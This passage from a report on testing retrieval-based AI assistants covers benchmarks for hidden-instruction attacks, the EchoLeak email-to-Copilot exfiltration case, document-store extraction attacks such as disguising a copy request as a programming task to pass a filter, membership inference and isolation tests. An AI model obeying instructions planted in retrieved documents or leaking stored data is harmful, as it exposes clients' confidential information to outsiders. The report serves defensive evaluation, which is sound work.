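BIPIA measures utility separately, by running the same tasks without hidden instructions and checking how many words of the reference answer appear in the model's reply. Putting the document and the user's request in separate turns of the conversation, as a defence, cut GPT-4's attack success rate from 31% to 21% with no loss on this measure. Retraining worked better on Vicuna, a family of small open models, and the best retrained versions obeyed fewer than 1% of the hidden instructions.

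One retrained version of Vicuna-13B shows why a single utility score isn't enough. Retraining cut its attack success rate from 15% to 2% and barely changed its score on the BIPIA tasks, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.2 to 1.7 out of 10. A tester who looked only at the BIPIA tasks would have missed that damage and recommended the model.

BIPIA is dated, since its models are from 2023 or earlier. *SoK* (2026) also notes that BIPIA's injected sentences are plain commands, with nothing added to get them past a defence. Researchers still use BIPIA, but not always in the same way. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses a language model as judge, which counts any influence from the hidden instruction as a successful attack and tends to count unclear cases as successes too, so its figures can't be compared with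 the original ones.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a newer benchmark for medicine, released in February 2026. Of its 9,697 test items, 582 put the attack in a retrieved document. The rest are attacks typed by the user, ordinary medical questions and borderline cases. A language model grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The attack success rate (ASR) counts answers graded 2 or higher, which could at least mislead. The Clinical Harm Event Rate counts only those graded 3 or higher, which could cause serious harm.

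The same model can look very different on the two measures. Without a defence, Qwen-2.5-32B and BioMistral-7B both had an ASR of 59% on poisoned documents, or 38 of 64 test cases. Only one of Qwen's answers was seriously harmful, compared with 25 of BioMistral's. For the accounting firm, an unwanted recommendation and a disclosed bank loan would likewise each count as one successful attack.

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues ran an additional check on GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in any of the four benchmarks covered here. The model gave no seriously harmful answers to the 64 poisoned-document cases, but its ASR was still 41%. With so few cases, the true rate of serious harm could be nearly 6%. Oddly, the judge recorded 52 refusals and 26 successful attacks, so it must have counted at least 14 answers as both. Lee and colleagues describe the check as limited and don't use it to rank the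 model.

Measured harm rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. On attacks typed by the user, each of the 13 models in the original study had a serious-harm rate between 50% and 88% under the main judge, but none exceeded 2% when Mixtral-8x7B was the judge. Two physicians agreed well with each other on a sample of answers, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't calibrate the automated judge. I would therefore not write any absolute MPIB figure into a contract.

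MPIB also tests more than hidden commands. Its ten templates for poisoned documents include exaggerated evidence, invented citations and altered drug doses, which are false facts of the kind covered in the previous section. If a vendor cites such a test to claim resistance to indirect prompt injection, the buyer should ask how many of the planted texts contained instructions to the model.

Both benchmarks place the attack in the model's context from the start. Lee and colleagues state that they measure harm once a poisoned document has been retrieved and do not evaluate the security of a whole RAG system. They did check that ordinary search tools could find the poisoned documents, and these consistently ranked in the top three, but each search covered only ten documents. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an invoice would rank against 1,000 chunks.

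### Tests of the whole application

In August 2024, *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino) tested complete question-answering applications built with LangChain, a common framework for such software. It varied ten settings, including chunk size, search method and model. The document store held 3,000 unrelated documents alongside those with the correct answers. The attacker knew roughly what users would ask but not the exact wording.

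Most attacks reportedly succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if answers that gave both the correct and the malicious version count as successes. In the default application, 40% looks more like a ceiling, since the four published attacks tested there produced the malicious answer alone in 11% to 39% of cases.

Their results also show that a retrieval score can't replace a test of the whole system, because it can rank attacks in the wrong order. In the configuration they selected as the most robust, one attack got an average of 3.9 malicious chunks into the prompt and hijacked 32% of the answers, while another got only 2.7 chunks in but hijacked 43%.

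Rag 'n Roll's documents carry false answers too, so it tests the full route into the prompt but not whether the model follows a command. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests both with OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark released in January 2026. It contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions hidden in five kinds of place. The harness (software that runs the same attacks and defences on different systems under the same conditions) takes each page through ingestion, retrieval and answer generation. Testers can change the search method and switch defences on or off.

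Sanitising, one of the defences, strips hidden parts of a page before indexing, and normalising removes invisible and look-alike characters. The full set of defences also requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the hidden instruction.

| Where the instruction is | No added defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All defences |
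|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text marked as hidden | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

A tester who tried only text marked as hidden would conclude that sanitising works and normalising doesn't, while one who tried only invisible characters would conclude the opposite. Neither defence helps much against a supplier who writes the instruction in the visible body of an invoice. Guo and Wei found that visible commands made up 49% of the failures that remained after the defences were applied.

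Guo and Wei also repeated the test on 2,350 real web pages with attacks adapted to get past defences. Adaptation raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without added defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all of them. The attacker did not know the system's prompt, and they leave testing one who does to future work. On the benchmark itself, sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

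OpenRAG-Soc is the closest of the four to the test the accounting firm needs, but I would want another group to run it before relying on its results. The main experiments used open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Guo and Wei say they checked their automatic scorer on 1,200 answers, but the counts they publish add up to 1,400. Wider adoption is also uncertain. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) adopts the harness only "conceptually", as the setting for its own defence.

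### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what a test of the model alone would miss. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. Its reply contained confidential data in a form that the employee's software passed on to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

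Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classes it as an injection flaw in a hosted service. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives Microsoft's own severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak was a working demonstration by researchers, not a known theft.

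Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email and could expose data from the inbox. That flaw was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click a link.

A test that pasted the email into a prompt could have shown that the model would follow the email's instructions, but not that an outsider's email would be retrieved alongside internal files or that Microsoft's filter for injection attempts would miss it. It also would not have covered how the attack got data past Copilot's filter for external links and the browser's restrictions on which sites it could contact. The data left only after the model had finished writing, so a judge reading the reply for false or offensive statements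 might have found nothing wrong.

The same test could also miss a repair. If a vendor keeps the same model but blocks every route by which data can leave, the model's score doesn't change.

### From upload to effect

The retrieval and steering rates from the poisoning tests therefore need a third factor for hidden instructions, namely whether obeying has any effect outside the model:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{followed})$$

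BIPIA measures only the middle factor. Suppose two assistants each retrieve the supplier's instruction for half of the relevant questions. Assistant A follows it 10% of the time and has no check on outgoing data, so it leaks on 5% of the questions. Assistant B follows it 30% of the time but blocks 95% of the resulting leaks, so it leaks on 0.75%. A would score better on the model-only test, although B is the safer product.

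Model-only tests are still useful because they cost less to run, help developers choose a model, and don't count on the search missing the attacker's text. An attacker can send several emails worded to match likely questions, so it makes sense to test what happens once one is retrieved. But it is a mistake to report the results as the security of the whole product.

A small leak rate per question can also be misleading when one disclosure is enough. The planted invoice stays in the store and could cause a leak each time somebody asks a relevant question. If each question carried an independent 0.75% risk, the chance of at least one leak over 400 questions would be about 95%. The true figure could be much lower because the risks aren't independent. An attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. The tester should run a long series of realistic questions against the same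 planted document and also report how often at least one attempt succeeds.

For the accounting firm, the tester could put an invented secret in Client B's files and upload a document containing an instruction to disclose that secret through the supplier's normal route. The tester would log whether the search retrieved the document, whether the model followed the instruction, and whether the secret appeared in a reply, an outgoing request or a tool's input. Access rights may limit what the model can reach, so the test should use a real employee's permissions rather than an administrator's.

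The log should also grade the harm from each successful attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) observes that BIPIA and newer benchmarks for AI agents mainly score success as yes or no. The firm might assign grade 1 to a stray sentence in a summary, grade 2 to a biased recommendation, and grade 3 to a disclosure or unauthorised payment. A contract could then allow a few grade 1 cases but no grade 3 cases.

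The utility test also needs documents that contain legitimate instructions, such as a demand for payment within 30 days on an invoice or a client's request for copies of their accounts. The assistant has to report these requests accurately without acting on them, and a defence that deletes every command would remove information the accountant needs. OpenRAG-Soc includes harmless commands for this reason, and the firm could use its own past correspondence for the same purpose.

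## Measuring how much of the document store leaks

In the last test, the invented secret leaked because a planted document contained an instruction to disclose it. An attacker can also ask questions, without planting anything, to extract text or infer whether a given document is in the store. The latter, called membership inference, can do harm even if no text leaks, for instance when the document is an insolvency notice. Someone who steals the embeddings can try to reconstruct the text from them without querying the assistant. A system may resist one of these attacks and fail against another, so a tester needs a separate measure for each.

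### Counting recovered text

In a typical extraction attack, each query has one part meant to retrieve chunks the attacker hasn't seen yet and another that asks the model to copy out whatever it retrieved. Suppose somebody at Client A sends 200 such queries to a version of the accounting firm's assistant that retrieves 5 chunks at a time. That makes 1,000 retrievals. If 40% of them are repeats, 600 distinct chunks reach the prompt, and if the model reproduces half of those, the attacker ends up with 300 of the firm's 1,000 chunks:

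$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{distinct chunks reproduced}}{\text{chunks in the store}} = \frac{200 \times 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 30\%$$

The 30% is meaningless without the 200 queries. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran one extraction attack, PoR, for up to 6,000 queries (they do not name the dataset):

| Queries sent | Share recovered | Gain per 100 queries since the previous row |
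|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 | 62.7% | 1.6 points |
| 4,000 | 78.2% | 0.8 points |
| 6,000 | 83.7% | 0.3 points |

A vendor could truthfully report that the same attack on the same product recovers 30% or 84% of the document store, depending on how many queries the test allows. Knowing the number of queries also lets a firm estimate how much a usage limit would slow the attack. At 20 queries a day, the attacker needs 25 days to recover the first 30% and 300 days to recover the full 84%, which gives the firm much longer to notice. A test report should therefore plot the share of the store recovered against the number of queries, or at least give the number needed to recover 10%, 30% and 50%.

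Most published scores don't divide by the size of the store. LeakDojo's main score divides the number of leaked chunks by the most the attacker could have retrieved, which is the number of queries times the chunks per query. In the example above, both denominators are 1,000, but in LeakDojo's own results they differ widely. The highest score, 88.3%, corresponds to about 880 of the 577,401 Enron emails in the store, or 0.15%. A score of 60.5% on a medical collection of 3,633 documents corresponds to about 600 documents, or 17%. If the firm's assistant retrieved its usual 20 chunks per question, the denominator for 200 queries would be 4,000, and an attacker who stole the entire store would score only 25%.

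The score is still reasonable for comparing attacks under a fixed budget, which is how LeakDojo uses it. The firm, however, wants to know how much of its own document store has leaked.

### Six attacks and four defences

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six extraction attacks that earlier researchers had tested on different data with different measures. They ran the attacks on four stores, which held medical consultations, Enron emails, text about Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately. Its retrieval score is the number of distinct target chunks retrieved divided by the total number of chunks retrieved, which would be 60% in the accounting example.

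The table gives this score without a defence and with a similarity threshold, which discards chunks that do not match the query closely enough.

| Attack | How it writes its queries | No defence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Builds word strings whose embeddings lie far from anything already taken | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| RandomEmb | Builds word strings that match randomly chosen embeddings of ordinary English | 56.9% | 28.7% |
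| CopyBreak | Has a language model try new subjects and continue passages already taken | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions about subjects that have produced answers before | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| RandomToken | Strings together random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| RandomText | Has a language model write random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

IKEA's score rose when the defence was on, probably because the denominator shrank. A threshold reduces the number of chunks retrieved, and if it removes mostly repeats, the share of distinct chunks rises. To use invented numbers, 245 distinct chunks out of 1,000 retrieved is 24.5%, while 94 out of 300 is 31.3%, even though the attacker got fewer than half as many distinct chunks. A buyer who saw only the percentages would conclude that the defence had helped the attacker.

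The scores are also lower bounds, because all six attacks improved when Qi and colleagues made each one avoid queries similar to its own earlier ones. RandomEmb, for example, rose from 56.9% to 71.8% without a defence. DGEA, the strongest attack in the table, did well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the system. IKEA and CopyBreak worked about equally well either way, since their queries are natural sentences, which keep their meaning from one embedding model to another. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives a vendor some protection against DGEA but hardly any against IKEA.

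Qi and colleagues measured how closely the generated answer matched the retrieved text in wording and in meaning. On a Vietnamese medical dataset, RandomToken scored 100% on shared words and IKEA scored 2%. IKEA never asks for a copy, so the model paraphrases. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, which compares IKEA's single paragraph with all the retrieved texts joined together. A defence that told the model to summarise cut RandomToken's score to 4%. The model had stopped copying, but a summary can still reveal facts such as the terms of a loan.

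SAGE, a defence that rewrites the whole store in advance so the original wording can't be copied, reduced similarity of meaning more than the other defences that act on wording, but similarity still averaged 53% across all attacks. Qi and colleagues consider SAGE impractical for large collections because rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. The accounting firm's store is closer in size to the Pokémon collection, which has 1,300 entries and cost $1.60 to rewrite.

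### What LeakDojo adds

LeakDojo also uses six attacks and four datasets, but with fourteen language models. It lets a tester change the model, the search components, the attack or the defence separately. It counts a chunk as leaked if more than half of its words appear in the answer in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The table shows its main score for four attacks on the Enron emails, each with 200 queries.

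| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| TGTB | 72.3% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |
| IKEA | 23.2% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

The model that looks safe depends on the attack used to test it: DeepSeek-V3 under PoR, GPT-5.1 under RAG-Thief. The three models retrieved similar numbers of emails under PoR, so the difference in leakage under that attack came mainly from whether each model obeyed its particular request to copy. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.58 between how well models follow instructions and how often they leak, much as Yi and colleagues found for hidden instructions.

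Zhang, Dong and colleagues conclude that leakage is close to the product of two rates, the share of retrievals that bring in new chunks and the share of queries that make the model leak. The calculation at the start of this section has the same form. The product is a good estimate for the attacks in the table. With DeepSeek-V3, RAG-Thief had rates of 74.8% and 97.3%, which predict 73% leakage, and the measured figure was 64%. For PoR with the two other models, the prediction is almost exact. But LeakDojo counts a query as successful if at least one of its five chunks leaks, so the product holds only when a model that copies one chunk also copies the rest. In another LeakDojo experiment, Qwen-3-32B had rates of 82.8% and 26.0%, which predict 21.5% leakage, but the measured figure was 5.9%. The tester should therefore count reproduced chunks directly.

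Repeated runs matter too. Changing the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words, moved PoR's score on the medical data between 39% and 57%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues call this effect small. The score showed no clear trend as the temperature rose, which suggests that much of the spread is chance. If so, a ten-point difference between two products could also be chance.

Their results for defences show why the attacker has to be adaptive, knowing the defence and adjusting to it. With DeepSeek-V3 and a store of financial texts, a filter for suspicious queries cut PoR's score from 48.7% to 0.2%. When the researchers disguised the copying request as a routine programming task, the score rose to 57.9% with the filter still on. A second filter, which blocks answers that resemble the retrieved text too closely, brought it down to 26.9%.

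### Faithfulness and leakage

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports its claims. LeakDojo reports in its abstract that improving faithfulness can increase the risk of leakage, and describes an inherent trade-off. If that were right, a firm that wants accurate answers would have to accept some theft.

The evidence is a set of correlations on three datasets, each tested with six models in four versions of the system. The versions range from a plain one to one that also reranks the chunks, rewrites the question and summarises the chunks before passing them to the model. The correlation, calculated from the 24 published pairs of scores for each dataset, is about 0.57 for scientific texts (SciFact), 0.51 for medical texts (NFCorpus) and 0.83 for financial texts (FiQA).

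Much of this correlation comes from the summariser runs and one model, Gemma-3-27B. The summariser cuts text out of the chunks before the model answers, which usually lowers both scores without one causing the other. Gemma is both unusually faithful and unusually leaky. Without the summariser runs and Gemma, 15 pairs remain for each dataset, and the correlations fall to −0.06 for SciFact and −0.09 for NFCorpus. Only FiQA still shows a link, at 0.51.

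Some models also don't fit the pattern. In the plain system, Qwen-2.5-14B had the highest faithfulness on SciFact (91%) and leaked 3%, while Gemma scored 88% and leaked 14%. On NFCorpus, Kimi-K2 was more faithful than Qwen-2.5-14B (79% to 61%) but leaked less than half as much. It is unclear whether attack queries or the datasets' ordinary questions produced these leaks. If ordinary questions did, some of what was counted as leakage is just a model quoting its source, as a faithful model might.

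Faithfulness and leakage are correlated in the published data, but the data don't show that making a system more faithful makes it leak more. To test that, one would change only the system's faithfulness, for example by adding an instruction to stick to the sources, and run the same attacks before and after.

### Membership inference

An attacker can test whether a certain letter is in Client B's file by asking the system questions that only somebody with the letter could answer. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack. A language model writes 30 natural questions about the target document, and the attacker checks how many the system answers correctly. This costs less than two cents per document. The attacker needs the document, or a good idea of its contents, but no access to the store.

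Earlier attacks were more direct. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes one that asks the system whether a text is part of its context. It identified between 22% and 85% of the stored documents, depending on the model and dataset, with no false alarms. But a detector based on GPT-4o flagged all of these queries as attacks, compared with only 1.2% of the queries from Naseh and colleagues. A membership test that includes only direct queries will therefore overstate how effective a simple query filter is.

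Attacks that guess whether a document is in the store are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half of the documents tested are in the store. This can be misleading because real attackers seldom face even odds. For example, an attacker might have 1,000 letters, of which only 10 are in the store.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored letters it recognises (true-positive rate) | 90% | 30% |
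| Other letters it wrongly flags (false-positive rate) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy at even odds | 90% | 65% |
| Correct accusations among the 1,000 letters | 9 | 3 |
| False accusations | 99 | 5 |

Attack A is far more accurate when half the letters tested are in the store, but only 8% of the letters it flags are actually there, so the attacker still doesn't know which letters are stored. About 38% of the letters attack B flags are in the store. This is why researchers report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. If attack A, tuned to the same false-positive rate of 0.5%, recognised only 5% of the stored letters, it would be the weaker attack despite its higher accuracy.

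Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many documents. With 100 letters outside the store, a single false alarm is a rate of 1%. A tester who wants a figure at a 0.5% false-alarm rate should have at least 1,000 letters outside the store, which allows five false alarms. The letters inside and outside the store must also be alike. If the stored letters are about Client B and the others are about another company, an attack can succeed by recognising the subject. One solution is to write 2,000 similar letters with invented details and put a random half into the store. As in the poisoning tests, invented details also keep the model from answering from its training data, a problem that Naseh and colleagues encountered.

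### Text from stolen embeddings

Query limits, answer filters and careful instructions to the model don't stop an embedding inversion attack, because the attacker never uses the assistant. The tester can give the attacker the embeddings of, say, 200 chunks and compare each reconstruction with the original. The recovered fraction is the share of chunks reconstructed above a stated quality threshold, and effort is measured in computing time instead of queries.

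The quality of a reconstruction needs at least two scores. A reconstruction that reads "the company owes the bank a large sum" is close in meaning to the chunk on Client B's loan but contains neither the amount nor the date. It would make sense for the firm to measure general similarity and also count how many names, amounts and dates the attack recovers exactly. As a baseline, the tester can have a language model guess what a typical accounting letter says without seeing any embedding. Any similarity that the guess also achieves comes from the predictability of such letters, not from the theft.

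Inversion results depend on what else the thief has, especially access to the same embedding model, which is easy to get if the model is public. Chunk length should also matter, because 256 numbers represent each chunk, whether it is a line from a ledger or a page of a contract, so the test should use the firm's own chunks. Many systems also store the text next to its embedding. If a thief can copy both, the inversion score is irrelevant, and it is more useful to ask the vendor where each is kept and who can read it.

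### Leakage depends on who is reading

All these scores count any recovered text as a loss, but a RAG system is supposed to repeat text from its documents. When one of the firm's accountants asks for the interest rate on Client B's loan, the correct answer repeats a line from the loan agreement. The same answer would be a leak if it went to somebody at Client A. If it went to Client B's own receptionist, only the firm could decide whether it was a leak.

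A tester can't measure leakage without a disclosure policy, a list of which reader may learn which fact and for what purpose. Extraction benchmarks in effect assume that nobody may have the stored text word for word. That suits a publisher selling access to a database, but an accounting firm's assistant would fail every time it quoted a contract to the accountant in charge. With a policy, the tester can report both the share of forbidden facts that the answers reveal and the share of permitted facts that they correctly provide. The second measure is needed because an assistant that refuses every question would get a perfect score on the first.

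Even with a clear policy, the measures can disagree about a single answer. Say the store contains this sentence:

*Maria Keller guaranteed the loan of 2 million euros, which Client B must repay by 30 June 2027.*

Somebody at Client A asks whether Client B can be trusted with a large order, and the assistant replies:

*Their finance director personally backs a seven-figure debt that falls due next summer.*

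| Measure | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Words of the stored sentence, in order | No leak: the two sentences share no words |
| Similarity of meaning | Closeness of the two embeddings | Probably a leak, depending on the threshold |
| Personal-data detector | Names, exact dates, account numbers | No leak: the answer contains none |
| Check of each protected fact | Whether the answer implies that the director guaranteed the loan | Leak |

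Client B has only one finance director, so the answer identifies Keller without naming her. Measuring similarity of meaning catches this, but it would also flag an answer that named the wrong person and year, because that answer is about the same subject. Checking for each protected fact comes closest to measuring what the firm cares about, but somebody has to list the facts first, and a language model or a person has to judge every answer.

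Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use this last approach for medicine in *MedPriv-Bench*. They assume that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why, and they draw on the rule in US health privacy law that a disclosure should contain only the minimum necessary. They inserted invented sensitive facts, such as that a patient lives in a car, into 2,938 published case descriptions and wrote questions that a model can answer better by using those facts. For that patient, a good answer mentions that medicines must be stored properly without revealing the car. One model scores the answer's clinical usefulness from 0 to 5, and another checks whether it implies any of the inserted facts.

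Every model leaked a great deal. Without protection, the share of inserted facts revealed ranged from 57% for GPT-5-nano to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-nano also had the highest usefulness, 4.89, so on these figures privacy and usefulness don't always conflict. Guan and colleagues tried three protective measures on both Llama3-70B and Med42-v2-8B. The table gives the results for Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model:

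| Protection | Usefulness (0 to 5) | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 72.8% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 3.71 | 67.6% |
| Retraining on good answers | 4.25 | 38.9% |
| Random changes to the choice of words | 3.03 | 20.5% |

Shorter answers also reduced leakage. GPT-5-nano, already instructed to protect privacy, revealed at least one fact in 54.6% of its answers. A 100-word limit reduced that to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. The accounting firm could easily try this.

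The absolute leakage figures are less reliable than the comparisons. On a sample of 350 answers from seven models, the automatic judge found leaks in 64% and human raters in 47%. The error varied by model. The judge found leaks in 80% of Qwen 3.6's answers and 28% of GPT-5-nano's, while human raters found them in 41% of each. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers, and the judge, which processes long texts in pieces, missed many of the leaks in them. GPT-5-nano's apparent lead in privacy may therefore be partly a measurement error. The benchmark also supplies the model with the right text instead of searching for it, so it measures what the model reveals, not what an outsider can get the search to retrieve. Checking whether the reader's permissions should have let the text through requires a separate test.

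### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn and, like certified robustness against poisoning, it covers attacks that nobody has tried. It requires the system to add enough randomness that its output would be almost as likely if any one document were missing. For two stores $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

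$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the system, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The formula limits membership inference. If $S$ is the set of outputs that make the attacker say "the letter is in the store", the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, ignoring $\delta$, an attacker can recognise at most 1.4% of the stored letters if $\varepsilon$ is 1, up to 74% if it is 5, and practically all of them if it is 10.

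Researchers often state $\varepsilon$ for a single answer, but the budgets add up across answers. *From One Query to Many* (Zhiyuan Zhang, 2026) surveys five such systems, with budgets of 1 to 40 per answer. At 10 per answer, 100 answers can use a total budget of 1,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Even at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per answer, the 30 questions in the attack by Naseh and colleagues would exhaust the guarantee.

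Two other designs avoid this growth. MURAG gives every document its own budget and stops using the document once that budget is used up. In the reported experiments each document could count towards only one answer, so the firm's assistant could no longer use the loan agreement after the first question about it. DP-SynRAG uses its budget once, to make an artificial copy of the store, and then answers any number of questions from the copy. Those answers can't draw on anything the copy fails to preserve. Its $\delta$ of 0.001 is also large for a store of 1,000 chunks, because the definition allows the system to reveal each document in full with a probability of up to $\delta$, which would permit one exposed chunk on average.

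The guarantee normally protects one document, but the firm needs to protect a whole client. If Client B owns 500 of the chunks, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per document gives Client B a much weaker general bound of 500. According to Zhang's survey, the guarantee also fails as soon as the system shows its sources, because showing a passage from the loan agreement proves that the agreement is in the store. But accountants will want to see the passage an answer came from, and in Guo and Wei's tests, the strongest set of defences against hidden instructions requires the model to cite a passage for every sentence.

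Differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) measures this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the right text better. On the Enron emails, the small, old model GPT-2 scored 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with ordinary retrieval. With a differentially private method called DPSparseVoteRAG, it scored 42.17 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 4.22 at 5 and 2.96 at 10, so at 1 and 5 the firm would have done better to switch retrieval off. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, but Zhang's survey also finds that DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needs an $\varepsilon$ of 10 or more per answer to be worth using. Newer methods reportedly need less. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that passes only privately chosen keywords to the model and beats answering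 without retrieval from an $\varepsilon$ of about 2. The method in *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) uses the privacy budget only for what public information can't supply.

For many of the firm's questions, though, no better method can help, because the answer is in a single document. Suppose the assistant would guess the interest rate on Client B's loan correctly 1% of the time without the loan agreement. With the agreement in the store and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it can give the correct rate at most 2.7% of the time, again ignoring $\delta$. The guarantee applies to every reader, so it keeps the rate from the firm's own accountant as well as from Client A. Differential privacy is better suited to questions about many documents, such as how late the clients' suppliers usually send their invoices, because no single invoice changes the answer much.

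## Measuring isolation between users and customers

Isolation means that no user's answers depend on documents that user is not allowed to read. Unlike differential privacy, it distinguishes between readers. If somebody adds, edits or deletes a file belonging to Client A, the answers Client B's staff receive must stay the same, but the accountant's answers may change.

Let $D_u$ be the part of the document store $D$ that user $u$ may read, and $M(D, u, q)$ the assistant's answer when $u$ asks question $q$. Isolation requires that for any two stores $D$ and $D'$ with $D_u = D'_u$, and for any set $S$ of possible answers,

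$$\Pr[M(D, u, q) \in S] = \Pr[M(D', u, q) \in S]$$

This is the formula for differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set to zero, applied only to the documents the user may not read. It compares probabilities because a model may word the same answer differently each time. Computer scientists have long studied such requirements under the name noninterference.

Isolation requires more than keeping Client A's text from Client B. It also fails if Client A's files cause a refusal, affect a count of matching files or change the order of the results that Client B sees. It doesn't prevent users from copying in bulk the documents they are entitled to read, which the extraction tests cover.

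### The paired marker test

To turn the definition into a test, the tester needs two versions of the store that differ only in Client A's files. One version contains an extra letter with an invented fact, for example that Client A has agreed to buy a warehouse for 4,318,207 euros. The tester then logs in as a member of Client B's staff and asks both versions the same questions. The price serves as the marker because it is too specific for the model to guess. If it appears in even one answer to Client B, isolation has failed, and the tester doesn't need statistics to show it.

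The questions must be about something the letter covers, such as "What did the company pay for its new warehouse?", rather than an unrelated topic like holiday pay. The tester should also ask them as Client A, because if the assistant can't find the letter for its owner, the letter's absence from Client B's answers doesn't show that the two clients are isolated. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, gives an example of this mistake from another kind of test. In an experiment with clinical notes, an attack that reconstructs text from embeddings scored only 0.009 out of 1 with no defence in place, so a low score with the defence on wouldn't show that the defence worked.

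Client A's letter could also change Client B's answers without the price appearing in them. To detect this, the tester must allow for random variation, since the model may answer the same question differently from the same store. One way is to ask every question twice without the letter and count how often the two answers differ in substance. Suppose they differ for 6% of the questions, and that answers with and without the letter differ for 9%. With 200 questions, the three-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so it could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 1.6 points, and the gap would be good evidence that the letter had an effect.

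A tester who can read the system's logs can avoid most of this noise by comparing the prompts instead of the answers. If Client B's prompts are identical with and without the letter, the letter can't have influenced what the model wrote.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

Suppose the search $R$ covers only what the user may read. In the notation of Tran and colleagues, with $F$ for the model and $P$ for its instructions, the answer is then

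$$y = F(q, R(q, D_u), P)$$

If two stores have the same $D_u$, the search returns the same chunks and the model receives the same input, so its answers have the same probabilities. This is enough to prove isolation for any model and anything the user types, so the vendor could switch models without proving it again.

The alternative is to search the whole store and instruct the model not to reveal other clients' data. Client A's letter can then enter Client B's prompt, and whether its contents appear in the answer depends on the model. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) object in *SD-RAG* that models given such instructions remain vulnerable to prompt injection.

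An auditor can read a filter's code and check that every search passes through it and that the client's identity comes from the login, not the question. If isolation depends on the model's discretion, there is no equivalent code to read, so the auditor can only ask questions and count the failures. Those results don't establish what the model will do with the next question.

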